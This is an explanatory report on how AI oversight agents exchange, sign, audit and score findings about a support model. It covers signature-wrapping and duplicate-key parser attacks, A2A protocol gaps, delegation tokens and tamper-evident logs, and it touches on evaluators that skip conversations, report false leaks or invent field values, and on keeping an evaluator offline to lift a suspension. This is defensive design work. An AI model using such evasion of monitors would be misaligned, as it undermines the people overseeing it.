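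Two years after Crockford's message, Bray's I-JSON specification banned duplicate names outright. It also lets a protocol require receivers to reject any message that breaks its rules. The ban applies after a program has decoded escaped characters, so `"risk"` and `"\u0072isk"` count as the same name. A plain text search would miss that duplicate, which is one reason to leave the check to the parser.

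Canonicalising a message without checking for duplicate keys can make things worse, because some parsers silently drop one of the duplicates. The remaining data may then produce exactly the bytes that the evaluator signed, so the signature check passes, but another component that reads the original message may use the other value.

XML has had this problem for longer. An XML signature can cover just one part of a document, and in a signature-wrapping attack, the software verifies the signed part but acts on an unsigned one. In 2012 Juraj Somorovsky and colleagues found serious signature-wrapping flaws in 11 of the 14 major frameworks they examined for SAML, an XML-based standard that lets people log in to many services with one account. In 2025 researchers reported related flaws in ruby-saml, a widely used library that read the same document with two XML parsers. When the parsers produced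 different results, an attacker with one validly signed document could log in as somebody else.

Developers have since fixed many of these libraries, so the 2012 figure is weak evidence of how secure XML software is today. Rundgren and colleagues also expect JSON to cause fewer problems than XML, where genuine signatures often failed because programs interpreted the complicated canonicalisation rules differently. JSON has no namespaces or default values to interpret. But a JSON receiver can still verify one reading of a message and act on another.

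Oversight agents may be especially prone to this, because many are built around a language model. Ordinary code would verify the signature on the parsed finding, while the model might read the original text, including any duplicate fields. The safest approach is to parse the message once, reject it if it breaks the rules, and give the model only the verified data.

### Guarantees missing from A2A

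A2A defines signatures for agent cards, but it identifies the sender of a message only through the connection. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) searched the version 1.0 specification for missing guarantees of this kind. To find problems that remain even when everyone follows the rules, they assumed that all parties obey every requirement and recommendation and turn on every optional safeguard.

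Language models first converted the specification's prose into 929 structured statements. One pass extracted definitions, such as the states a task can be in, and another extracted rules containing words such as "must" or "should". The models then used the only 283 statements that described states or changes between them to build a finite-state machine, a map of every condition an interaction can be in and every event that moves it to another. After they merged duplicates, the map had 37 states and 76 transitions. The models searched it for missing checks, such as a sensitive step that needs no authorisation, and tested each candidate against the specification. People reviewed the results between stages.

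Five searches produced 17 candidates. The automated check rejected one, and three authors reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four that existing rules already prevented. Excluding the duplicate, the precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map. It proposed nine attacks, and none passed the same checks.

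Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 of 84.6%. At that precision, this requires a recall of 100%, so they must have counted no missed gaps. They reviewed only what the searches produced, so the F1 doesn't measure how many gaps the method overlooked. They checked three of the gaps in formal models, and adding the proposed repair removed the problem each time. They left tests on running systems to future work.

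Delegated identity is one of those three. Under A2A, an agent can identify only its immediate caller. If the privacy evaluator asks a medical specialist agent to assess a passage, and the specialist asks a records agent for the patient's file, the protocol doesn't show the records agent that the request began with the evaluator. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that lists the originator and each later agent in the chain. They also propose credentials that work only for a particular sender and recipient.

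Lotfi and colleagues also found that the A2A specification has no ownership rule for contexts. A context groups related tasks under one identifier, and might contain everything an agent knows about an investigation. A2A ties each task to the client that created it, and they want similar protection for contexts: the server would record who created each one and refuse everybody else unless the owner has agreed to share it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity tools for agents, reads the same section of the specification as requiring authorisation checks on every operation. A developer who shares that reading might protect contexts too, but the security of an investigation shouldn't depend on each developer's interpretation.

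The claims on agent cards are another weak point. A card's signature shows who published a claim, such as that an agent can detect medical disclosures, but not whether the claim is true. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a third party could test the skill and sign a statement linking it to the agent, its key and a validity period. A client would check this statement before delegating sensitive work. They acknowledge that this wouldn't cover how the agent behaves at run time.

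Their list of gaps also includes the trust model for the keys that sign cards. They don't propose a separate fix, but a rule in their proposal for skills would help. Under that rule, clients take the testers' keys from a preconfigured list and never from an address on the card.

The team reported the identity and context gaps to A2A's maintainers and is working with them on changes. All 11 gaps concern agents in general but would matter at least as much in oversight, because oversight agents exist partly to deal with compliant but hostile participants.

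### Tokens that record who delegated what

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) introduces a token that keeps the kind of record A2A lacks. The token is a chain of signed blocks that agents can add to but can't remove anything from. In the running example, a human operator might sign an opening block that lets the privacy evaluator read the support model's transcripts, sets a spending limit and an expiry time, and allows at most two further delegations. The evaluator then adds a block that lets the medical specialist read only transcript S-1042.

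Each new block can only narrow the permissions in the one before. If the specialist tried to give a third agent access to every transcript, the token would fail verification. Each delegation block must also state the purpose of the delegation. When the specialist finishes, it can add a closing block with a hash of its result, so that an auditor can trace the result back to the operator's original permission. The closing block is optional, so a system must require it to have this record for every finding.

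Public-key signatures matter because an audit agent's evidence should be something the agent could not have produced itself. Macaroons, an earlier kind of token, also let each holder narrow the token's permissions, but anyone who checks one needs the secret that created it and could use that secret to forge others.

Prakash found that each delegation took up 340 to 380 bytes and that verifying a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In a test with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total response time. It also rejected all 600 attempted attacks. The protocol's designer also chose the attacks, so the timing results are stronger evidence than the attack results.

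Proposals differ on whether agents need a new kind of token. Kasselman and colleagues prefer to build on existing OAuth and workload-identity standards, and Lotfi and colleagues suggest OAuth Token Exchange for carrying the chain of delegation. Prakash objects that each exchange produces a new token with no record of the original authorisation. That overstates the problem, because the exchange standard has an optional field that can list earlier agents. But relying on that list means trusting the server that issued the token for every step, whereas in Prakash's design each agent signs its own step. The OAuth approach is reasonable inside one company that trusts its own server, but separate signatures are more useful between organisations that may later dispute who authorised what.

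### Provenance in a working system

Even a complete chain of delegation doesn't show the audit agent how the evaluator reached its answer. For that, the audit agent needs provenance, a record of where information came from and what happened to it on the way. Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents* lists four things to record: the data's origin, how agents transformed it, which decisions they used it for, and its quality and classification.

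Eon, a cloud data company, ran into both problems when it moved three of its AI assistant's agents behind A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, written by an Eon engineer in August 2026, explains that A2A had no standard place to identify the person asking a question. This affected the answers because teams and regions can define a term such as "active customer" differently. Eon put the user's identity inside the context identifier, and the receiving agent extracted it. This workaround depends on Eon controlling both agents and uses the same field for which Lotfi and colleagues found no ownership rule.

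Provenance was the biggest gap Eon found. A second person could not check an answer such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week". Eon wrote an A2A extension that attaches the query the agent ran, the definitions it used, the sources and how recent each one was, and a confidence level with caveats. For the privacy evaluator, the equivalent would be the hash of the transcript, the version of the model that read it, and the definition of disclosure it applied.

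Eon's agents cooperate, so they had little reason to falsify these details. Between oversight agents, the evaluator should sign the provenance together with the finding, and the audit agent should repeat some of the work. It could retrieve the transcript, compare its hash with the one in the finding and run the same check again. A language model may give a slightly different score the second time, so the audit agent would look for broad agreement rather than an identical score.

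### Audit logs and their limits

Signatures protect individual findings, but someone could still delete an inconvenient one from the archive. A hash-linked log makes this easier to detect. Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function. If someone changes or removes entry 40 of 100, the hash at that point changes, and so does every hash after it. Before agents can compare hashes they need the same byte form for each entry, and the IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), an individual's draft, would apply JCS to audit-log entries for this purpose.

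The links alone don't protect the log from whoever runs it, because the operator can change an entry and recompute everything after it. Regularly sending the latest hash to other parties makes such changes detectable. If the audit agent received the hash of entry 100 on Monday, the operator can't rewrite any of the first 100 entries on Tuesday without producing a mismatch. Entries added since Monday are still unprotected. The same hash gives the audit agent outside evidence that the first 100 findings existed by Monday, which a reviewer needs once the signing keys have expired.

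Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes a version of this for agent messages. The project already signed its agents' cards, but a reviewer couldn't prove that a particular message had passed between two agents with the inputs claimed. Now the software signs a receipt for every message sent or received, covering the task, the direction, a sequence number and a hash of the content. The log keeps the hash instead of the content, which suits a finding about a medical detail. But if the content is short and predictable, someone could hash likely diagnoses until one matched, unless the evaluator also adds a secret random value before hashing.

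Receipts on both sides help expose missing entries. If the evaluator's log shows a finding sent to the intervention agent but that agent's log has no matching receipt, either one of the logs is incomplete or the message never arrived. A jump from 17 to 19 in the sequence numbers also suggests that an entry or message is missing.

None of these checks can reveal a finding that the evaluator never wrote. Suppose the support model handles 1,000 conversations in a day and the evaluator's log contains 12 signed findings. The log would pass the same checks even if the evaluator had read only 300 conversations. To rule this out, the evaluator has to state which conversations it was supposed to examine and account for each one it skipped. An auditor can then compare that statement with the customer-support platform's list of conversations, which the evaluator doesn't control.

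## What should a message carrying a finding contain?

A signed finding that contains only a case number, the word "disclosure" and a risk of 0.8 leaves the intervention agent with a lot to guess, including whether the evaluator expects a response. A fuller message could look like this, with most of the hash left out:

```json
{
  "format": "finding/1.0",
  "id": "F-2087",
  "sender": "support.example/privacy-evaluator",
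  "recipient": "support.example/intervention-agent",
  "time": "2026-11-30T14:05:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-02T14:05:00Z",
  "act": "inform",
  "subject": {"system": "support-model", "version": "7.3", "deployment": "live"},
  "evidence": {"transcript": "S-1042", "sha256": "9f2c..."},
  "justification": "The reply gives one customer's diagnosis to another customer.",
  "category": {"vocabulary": "privacy-harms", "version": "2.1", "term": "third-party-disclosure"},
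  "score": {"value": 0.8, "scale": "probability that the event occurred"}
}
```

This layout is an illustration, not a published standard.

### What goes wrong without each field

The `format` field specifies the rules for reading the rest of the message, and a later retraction can refer to the finding by its `id`. The sender's name has to be in the message as well as in the TLS certificate, because an audit agent that gets the finding second-hand has no other way to identify whose key to check. Without `recipient`, somebody could redirect a genuine finding to a different agent.

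The `subject` field matters most when systems change. If the company replaces the support model overnight and the finding doesn't include the model's version, the intervention agent may suspend the new model for the old one's leak. The `act` field gives the message's purpose. The same content could be a report, a request for a second opinion or the withdrawal of an earlier report, and each needs a different response.

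The category needs a vocabulary version because definitions change. Suppose version 2.0 counts repeating a patient's own diagnosis to them as a disclosure, but version 2.1 doesn't. An auditor who compared monthly totals without knowing the versions would think privacy had improved when only the definition had changed. A score also needs a scale, because otherwise the receiver might compare a probability with a threshold meant for severity.

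A justification lets the receiver catch mistakes that a number alone would not reveal. A person who reads the reason can check whether the "other customer" is the patient's registered carer, in which case the disclosure may have been legitimate. The evidence hash identifies the exact version of the transcript the evaluator read, so nobody can edit the transcript afterwards and then dismiss the finding as baseless.

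If two findings about the same case give 0.8 and 0.3, the receiver needs `time` to know which is newer. `expires` limits how long the receiver may act on the finding. Without it, a suspension could last for months because nobody remembered to review it. But a suspension shouldn't end automatically when the finding expires, or an attacker could get the support model reinstated by keeping the evaluator offline for two days. It would be safer for the intervention agent to request a new evaluation at that point.

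### What a schema can check

JSON Schema is a widely used language for describing what a JSON message may contain. A schema for the finding could require all twelve fields, limit `act` to `inform`, `request` and `retract`, and reject fields it doesn't recognise. The rule for the score's value would be:

`"value": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1}`

A program that applies this rule rejects 80, "high" and even "0.8", which is text because of the quotation marks. The schema can also include conditional rules. For example, if `act` is `retract`, it could require a field naming the finding to withdraw and make the score optional.

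JSON Schema can't compare two values in the same message, so it can't require `expires` to be later than `time`. In its 2020-12 version, validators don't enforce date formats by default, so one might accept "yesterday" as a time. Ordinary code has to make both checks. Neither the schema nor this code shows whether the leak happened, and a message with a correctly formatted hash of the wrong transcript would pass the schema.

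XML is the better choice when a finding is mainly an annotated document. It allows tags within running text, so the evaluator could mark the exact words that disclose the diagnosis instead of storing their positions separately, as JSON would require. Schematron, a rule language for XML, can also compare fields, so it could enforce the order of the two dates. XML also makes sense where the receiving systems already use it, as many hospital systems do. However, XML signatures are prone to canonicalisation problems and wrapping attacks, which JSON mostly avoids.

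The history of STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression) is a reason to prefer JSON for short structured messages. Organisations use STIX to share intelligence about cyberattacks. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first version was hard to parse because it used XML with nested objects, and that it allowed two different structures for the same threat. Version 2, which OASIS standardised in 2017, switched to JSON and a flatter layout.

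### Reports, requests and retractions

The `act` field comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people use sentences to do things, such as promise, order or warn. In the early 1990s, a US research programme applied this idea to software in KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language). Each KQML message named its act separately from its content, so a receiver could recognise a question even if it couldn't interpret what was being asked. An agent could `tell` another agent something, `ask-one` for an answer, or `untell` a statement it no longer held.

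The early KQML specifications described these acts only informally, so two developers could implement the same word differently. FIPA (Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents), a standards body that began in 1996, wrote formal definitions for its own Agent Communication Language (ACL). Before agent i may inform agent j of a statement φ, this condition must hold:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

The sender i must believe the statement φ (Bᵢφ) and must not believe that the receiver j already has a view on it. That view could be a belief that φ is true or that it is false (Bifⱼφ), or an uncertain leaning either way (Uifⱼφ). The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe φ too (Bⱼφ), although FIPA left the receiver free to decide whether to trust the sender.

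Under this definition, the privacy evaluator uses `inform` correctly only if it believes that the disclosure took place, and the intervention agent cannot inspect that belief. Michael Wooldridge made this objection in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998). Testing whether a program complies with the standard would require working out its beliefs from its code and memory, and no one had a method that worked for arbitrary programs. Wooldridge noted that even with such a method, the test could take an impractical amount of computation. An evaluator built on a language model is especially hard to test because its weights contain no readable list of beliefs.

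Munindar Singh, in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), objected that definitions of communicative acts based on private mental states suit agents designed to be sincere and cooperative, but not open systems, where agents have different owners and compliance with a standard has to be testable from outside. Singh proposed defining these acts by the public commitments agents make to each other, because an observer can compare a commitment with what the agent does.

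For example, `inform` could commit the evaluator to stand by its claim until the claim expires, and to supply a transcript that matches the hash within ten minutes of a request. An audit agent with access to the message logs could then check whether the evaluator had complied, without knowing what it believed. But an evaluator could supply every transcript on time and still report false leaks, so someone would have to read some of the transcripts.

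Commitments also give `retract` a clearer meaning. FIPA's nearest act, `disconfirm`, requires the sender to believe the statement is false. But an evaluator that finds a fault in its own software may not know whether the leak happened. It only needs to stop vouching for the report, which KQML's `untell` and a cancelled commitment both allow.

FIPA finalised its main specifications in 2002 and became an IEEE standards committee in 2005, but its language has had no major revision since. A2A has no equivalent of the `act` field. The examples in *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* show messages with a role, `ROLE_USER` or `ROLE_AGENT`, and one or more parts, which can hold text, files or JSON data. Oversight agents that use A2A could put the whole finding in a data part, but they would have to agree among themselves on what `inform` commits the sender to.

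### Existing formats for similar messages

Programs in other fields already exchange results that resemble findings. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about how software is running, includes an event for evaluations of generative AI output. SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format) is an OASIS standard for reports from tools that scan source code for bugs. EARL (Evaluation and Report Language), from the web standards body W3C, is a language for describing the results of tests such as accessibility checks on websites.

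| Format | Score or result | Reasons and evidence | Withdrawal and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry evaluation event | A number, a label or both, with no field for the scale | Free-text explanation and the ID of the response | None |
| SARIF 2.1.0 | Severity level, and optionally a rank from 0 to 100 | Message, location in the code and file hashes | Users can mark a result as suppressed; no expiry |
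| STIX 2.1 | Confidence from 0 to 100 | Description and links to related objects | The creator can revoke an object; indicators can have an end date |
| EARL 1.0 | Passed, failed, can't tell, inapplicable or untested | Description and a pointer to the part tested | None |

OpenTelemetry's event is closest in subject, but it would need the most additions before another agent could safely act on it. STIX has the best support for withdrawing and expiring a claim. SARIF lets a report refer to a particular version of a taxonomy, as the finding's `category` field does.

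The example message lacks an equivalent of EARL's "can't tell", which would let an evaluator report that it couldn't open a transcript instead of inventing a score. Every Eval Ever, a JSON schema that the EvalEval Coalition launched in 2026 for publishing benchmark results, records a metric's minimum and maximum and whether a lower score is better. That last field would have shown whether a high module score in Kurishita's formula meant good alignment or danger. But the schema is for a model's results on a whole test, so it has no natural place for a single incident.

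### Governance protocols from 2026

Three proposals from early 2026 define messages specifically for governing AI agents. The message most like a finding is the EVAL record in ACGP's *Messages & Wire Protocol* (2026), an alpha specification last updated in March 2026. In this protocol, a "governance steward" supervises an "operating agent" and evaluates each governed action in an EVAL record. The record contains scores for five dimensions (including ethical alignment and tool safety), an overall quality score, a risk score, any hard rules that the action broke, and the decision. It can also include an explanation.

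One of ACGP's rules would improve the example finding. Each dimension has a status, such as `evaluated` or `unavailable`, and a steward must not report a failed or missing evaluator as an ordinary low score.

The risk score is less useful. In both of ACGP's example records it is 1 minus the quality score, so a risk of 0.092 means a quality of 0.908, not a 9.2% chance of harm. With the weights in the first example, an action that scored 0 for ethical alignment and 1 for everything else would have a risk of 0.20, below the 0.25 limit for approval. ACGP's hard rules, called tripwires, could still block it.

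In the second example, one dimension is unavailable and, according to a note, the calculation redistributes its weight. Spreading the weight proportionally over the other four dimensions gives a quality score of 0.668, but the record has 0.708. The scoring rules are in a separate document, so to check the total, a receiver would have to identify which version of the rules the steward used.

ACGP also shows why it helps to validate examples against a schema. It requires a TRACE, the record an agent sends of its own action, to include `context`, but the specification's main example has no such field at the top level and would fail validation. The example's values are also inconsistent: the user asks for a summary of a company's earnings, the reasoning concerns a defective product, and the action is a $250 refund. These are obviously placeholders, but a schema would accept the same mismatch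 in a real record because every value has the right type.

ACGP has no message for retracting an evaluation and no expiry field. It leaves key management and identity checks to whoever implements it.

The AEGIS Initiative, which maintains AGP-1, labels version 1.0 of the protocol "normative", meaning that implementers must follow it to conform (AEGIS, 2026). An AI system sends a proposed action, and the governing server replies with one of four decisions: allow, deny, escalate to a person, or require the user's confirmation. Other messages report what happened afterwards and let auditors query the records. The server must give identical decisions for identical requests and policies, which would be hard if it relied on a language model's variable scores.

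*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) is an individual's Internet-Draft that Aylward intended as informational rather than as a standard. It was due to expire on 30 July 2026. Unlike the other two, it includes a council of five oversight agents, called "Wardens", that independently assess each update an agent proposes to make to itself. If at least three Wardens call the update low-risk, the authority approves it automatically. If any Warden calls it high-risk, or the Wardens disagree, it goes to human reviewers. Both rules apply when three Wardens call an update low-risk and two don't, and Aylward doesn't specify which takes priority.

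Every message in AIGA's flow diagram passes between an agent and the authority that governs it. ACGP and AGP-1 also focus on this relationship. A developer could reuse their fields to report a finding, but would still have to design the exchange between two oversight agents, including retractions and requests for a second opinion.

### Which fields people fill in

Optional fields help only if senders use them. Jin and colleagues collected about 6 million STIX objects that ten public sources had shared between October 2014 and April 2023. Of these, 2.3 million were version 2 indicators, which describe signs of an attack such as a malicious web address. Every indicator had a pattern to look for and a start date, which the standard requires. Only 10.20% identified their creator and 1.43% had an end date, both of which are optional.

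Senders also used free text where the standard offered a more precise field. Among version 2 indicators that mentioned an attack pattern, 98% did so only in the description, where a program can't easily extract it. Jin and colleagues found these cases with a keyword search, which was 87% accurate when they checked 100 descriptions by hand. Structured fields had errors too. In 19% of threat actor objects, the name was that of a piece of malware or a method of attack. A schema wouldn't have detected this, since all of these names are text.

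In practice, senders used little of the standard's own vocabulary. In one field for the type of malware, they used only two of the 18 available terms. They also spelled names differently, for example "Wancry" for WannaCry.

Jin and colleagues suggest naming the producer to make data more trustworthy, and report that objects with a named producer tended to be more accurate. At least one security scanner flagged 99.79% of web addresses with a named producer, compared with 77.74% of those without one. This evidence is weak, because all the web addresses with a named producer came from PhishTank, whose quality may explain the difference. Among IP addresses, those with a named producer were flagged less often, though there were only 15 of them.

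These figures come from public feeds, and Jin and colleagues excluded commercial ones. They also think that the sources' different web forms and default options affected which fields people used. An oversight agent wouldn't tire of filling in forms, so it might leave fewer blanks. But a language model that has to complete every field may invent a plausible value, which is harder to notice than a blank. The evaluator's ordinary code should therefore add the sender, time and hash, and leave the model only the fields that need judgement.

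### When the format changes

A2A changed its message format when it moved from version 0.3 to 1.0 in March 2026, and agents did not all upgrade at the same time. Version 0.3 labelled each event with a field called `kind` and described a running task as `working`. Version 1.0 removed `kind`, so the name of the enclosing field now identifies the event, and changed `working` to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. According to Ghumare, the new JavaScript tools reached general release only on 22 July, four months after the specification, so some systems had to run both versions for a while.

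*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a hands-on guide, tests the Python tools in six pairings of old and new clients and servers. Five worked. The sixth, an old client with a new server in its default setup, failed because the client looked for the agent's address at the top level of the agent card, but version 1.0 had moved it into a list. The server's developer has to turn on compatibility with version 0.3.

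A2A defines an error for mismatched versions, but the old client in this test crashed while reading the card, before it could send a request and receive the error. The version number had moved into the same list as the address. The finding's `format` field should therefore stay in the same place in every future version, so that an old program can find it and detect that it can't read the rest.

Unlike that client, which failed visibly, an A2A JavaScript client silently skips every event without a `kind` field, according to protolabsai's developer documentation. If an intervention agent's software did this, it would receive the evaluator's findings and act as if there were none.

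Tests can overlook the same problem. zeroasterisk's bug report on A2A's compatibility tests, *ITK*, explains that the streaming tests passed because they checked only the final combined text, not the format of the individual events. To avoid failures, a developer adding support for another programming language had to hide the new agent's ability to stream.

The receiver can reduce this risk by acknowledging each finding it parses and returning an error for any it can't parse. The evaluator can then treat a missing acknowledgement as a failed delivery and alert a person.

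### Does a fixed format make a model reason worse?

If a language model writes the finding, asking for JSON could affect the judgement as well as its presentation. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made this concern prominent by showing that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to use formats such as JSON or XML. Stricter formats generally caused larger losses.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated two possible causes of the loss of accuracy. One is the request for a format in the prompt, and the other is constrained decoding, in which software stops the model from writing text that would break the format. They asked six open-weight models to answer maths, science and logic problems in four formats, with and without constrained decoding. Of the 144 comparisons with free text, 72 showed a significant loss of accuracy and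 only 4 a significant gain. The request alone reduced accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and constrained decoding reduced it by another 1.6.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing on average when a format was requested but not enforced. With constrained decoding, which enforces the format, GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.2 points on maths problems in JSON but lost 59.4 in XML. Lee and colleagues treat the XML loss as a fault specific to that model. Developers should therefore test the exact combination of model, format and enforcement that the evaluator will use.

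Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports a very different result for Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON, while the stronger Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Much of Haiku's loss came from truncation, where the model reached its output limit before it finished. Fan's schema required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe an approach and verify each step before answering. Lee and colleagues used other schemas and a broader set of maths problems, which may explain why they saw no loss.

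To separate the effect of the format from that of the extra content, Fan also asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Haiku then scored 80.7%, so the extra content accounted for 8 points of the loss and the JSON for the other 28. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when it had enough room to finish every answer, so truncation doesn't explain every case.

The size of the loss depended on how much the format restricted the model. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text and 51% when it could return any valid JSON, a difference that was not statistically significant. It scored 34% with Fan's detailed schema and 10% when it had to answer through a function call, where it filled in values for a program without writing any reasoning first.

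Other research also suggests that format isn't harmful in itself. Fan cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Fan also cites CRANE, a 2025 method that keeps constrained decoding but leaves room for free reasoning.

Both 2026 studies recommend letting the model reason freely before it produces the structured answer. In Fan's test, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its 59.6% in free text. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy, either by sending a second request to reformat the answer or by turning on the model's built-in reasoning.

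Neither study tested models on spotting privacy leaks, and most of the models were small or are now old. Small models are still relevant because a company that monitors every conversation has a reason to use cheap ones. Stronger models may also lose accuracy on tasks near their limits. Fan found that Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, but the difference was only seven problems out of 133.

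The privacy evaluator should therefore analyse the transcript in free text before filling in the finding. If it has to do both in one JSON output, the justification should come before the category and score, as in the example message. A language model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after the score can't influence it.

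## Can risk scores from different agents be compared or combined?

In the example finding, the `scale` field defines 0.8 as the probability that the event occurred. Without that field, the number could have at least six meanings, each allowing different arithmetic.

| What 0.8 is | What it means for the suspected leak | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | There is an 80% chance that the leak happened | Multiply it by a cost, or update it with new evidence |
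| Severity grade | The leak is serious, if it happened | Sort findings graded on the same scale |
| Probability times severity | The expected harm is 0.8 units | Add it to the expected harm of other events, if severity has real units |
| Rank | The case looks worse than 80% of some comparison set | Sort cases within that set |
| Classifier's raw output | The model leans towards "leak" | Sort that model's outputs |
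| Confidence in the verdict | The evaluator is 80% sure of its answer, whatever the answer is | Convert it to a probability, if the verdict is known and the confidence is reliable |

Severity grades may not be evenly spaced, so 0.8 is not necessarily twice as bad as 0.4, and an average of such grades has no clear meaning. Multiplying probability by severity also loses information. A 90% chance of a trivial leak (severity 0.1) and a 10% chance of a serious one (severity 0.9) both come to 0.09, though the intervention agent might need to log the first and block the second.

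Confidence is the easiest to misread. If the evaluator reports "no leak" with confidence 0.8, the chance of a leak is 20%, but a receiver that gets only the number may treat it as 80%. Llama Guard, a widely used content-safety model, outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026) describes using the probability of that first word as the score, so the receiver also needs the word to interpret the score.

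### Two probabilities, three answers

Suppose a second privacy evaluator examines the same suspected leak and reports 0.7. Both numbers are probabilities of the same event. To combine them, it helps to use odds, which are the probability that something happened divided by the probability that it didn't. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and 0.7 is odds of about 2.33. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

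posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a leak before anyone looks at the evidence, based on how common leaks are. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a leak than if there wasn't.

If both evaluators assumed that 1% of conversations contain a leak, their prior odds were 1/99. To reach odds of 4, the first must have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 × 99 = 396. The second's ratio was 2.33 × 99 = 231. If their evidence is independent, the receiver multiplies both ratios by the prior odds once:

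(1/99) × 396 × 231 = 924

Odds of 924 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.999. This is higher than the probability either evaluator reported because each started with a low prior probability of a leak and had different evidence strong enough to outweigh it.

Suppose instead that both evaluators assumed half of all conversations contain a leak. This could happen if their developers tuned them on balanced data, like Gosmar and Dahl's test set. The prior odds would be 1, so the likelihood ratios would be only 4 and 2.33. If the true rate in live conversations is 1%, the same two reports give combined odds of (1/99) × 4 × 2.33 = 0.094, a probability of about 0.09.

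In the third case, the second evaluator read the same passage as the first, or repeated its finding. There is only one piece of evidence, so the receiver may count only one likelihood ratio. With the 1% prior, the answer stays at about 0.8, or 0.7 if the second evaluator read the passage more accurately.

The sender therefore has to include a definition of the event, the prior it assumed, and pointers to the evidence with each score. It could also send the likelihood ratio instead of the prior and the probability. A language model probably can't state its own prior, but its operator can estimate the ratio from tests. If the evaluator gives scores near 0.8 to 20% of known leaks and 0.1% of harmless conversations, a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 200.

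### Measuring and repairing calibration

This arithmetic works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 80% of the cases scored at 0.8 turn out to be leaks. Afrin and Shihab (2026) stress in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a judge's calibration depends on the mix of cases.

To measure calibration, testers need cases with known answers. Suppose the evaluator gives 50 conversations a score of 0.9, and 35 of them (70%) contain leaks. It gives another 50 a score of 0.3, and 15 of them (30%) contain leaks. A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the stated probability. A calibrated evaluator's points lie on the diagonal, but here the point for 0.9 lies below it.

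Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gaps in one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in group b, N is the total, p̄_b is the group's average score and ȳ_b its observed share of leaks. The example gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. But an evaluator that gave all 100 conversations a score of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero, because half of them contain leaks, and it would be useless.

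The Brier score avoids this problem by averaging the squared error over individual cases:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The evaluator in the example scores 0.23 and the useless one 0.25. If someone corrects the 0.9s to 0.7, the Brier score improves to 0.21.

Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate scores, divides the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) by a number T fitted on labelled cases. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3), while 0.5 stays the same. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. The added number can correct a wrong base rate. Changing the prior from 50% to 1% means subtracting about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99.

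Neither repair normally changes the order of the scores, so neither helps an evaluator that can't distinguish leaks from harmless replies. A good ranking also doesn't mean the probabilities are right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that predict whether a safety filter's decision is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, these models ranked decisions well, but even the best pairing of model and filter had an ECE of 0.206.

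### How well calibrated are AI judges?

Most of the evidence comes from language models that grade answers for correctness or quality. This evidence is relevant to oversight agents because the task has the same structure, but the answers are seldom about safety and none are written to fool the judge.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models to pick the correct answer from each of 350 pairs, in which the other answer was subtly wrong, and to state their confidence. Most of the models were overconfident. The two best-calibrated models had an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o chose correctly in 50% of cases and had an ECE of 39 points. Its ECE was higher when its confidence was taken from its agreement with itself over ten runs (47 points) or from its word probabilities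 (45 points).

Some newer models are much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one human volunteer. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, scored 0.367. Larger models consistently did better than smaller ones from the same generation, which is a concern for operators who use cheap models to monitor every conversation. However, these models were rating their own answers, not another system's behaviour.

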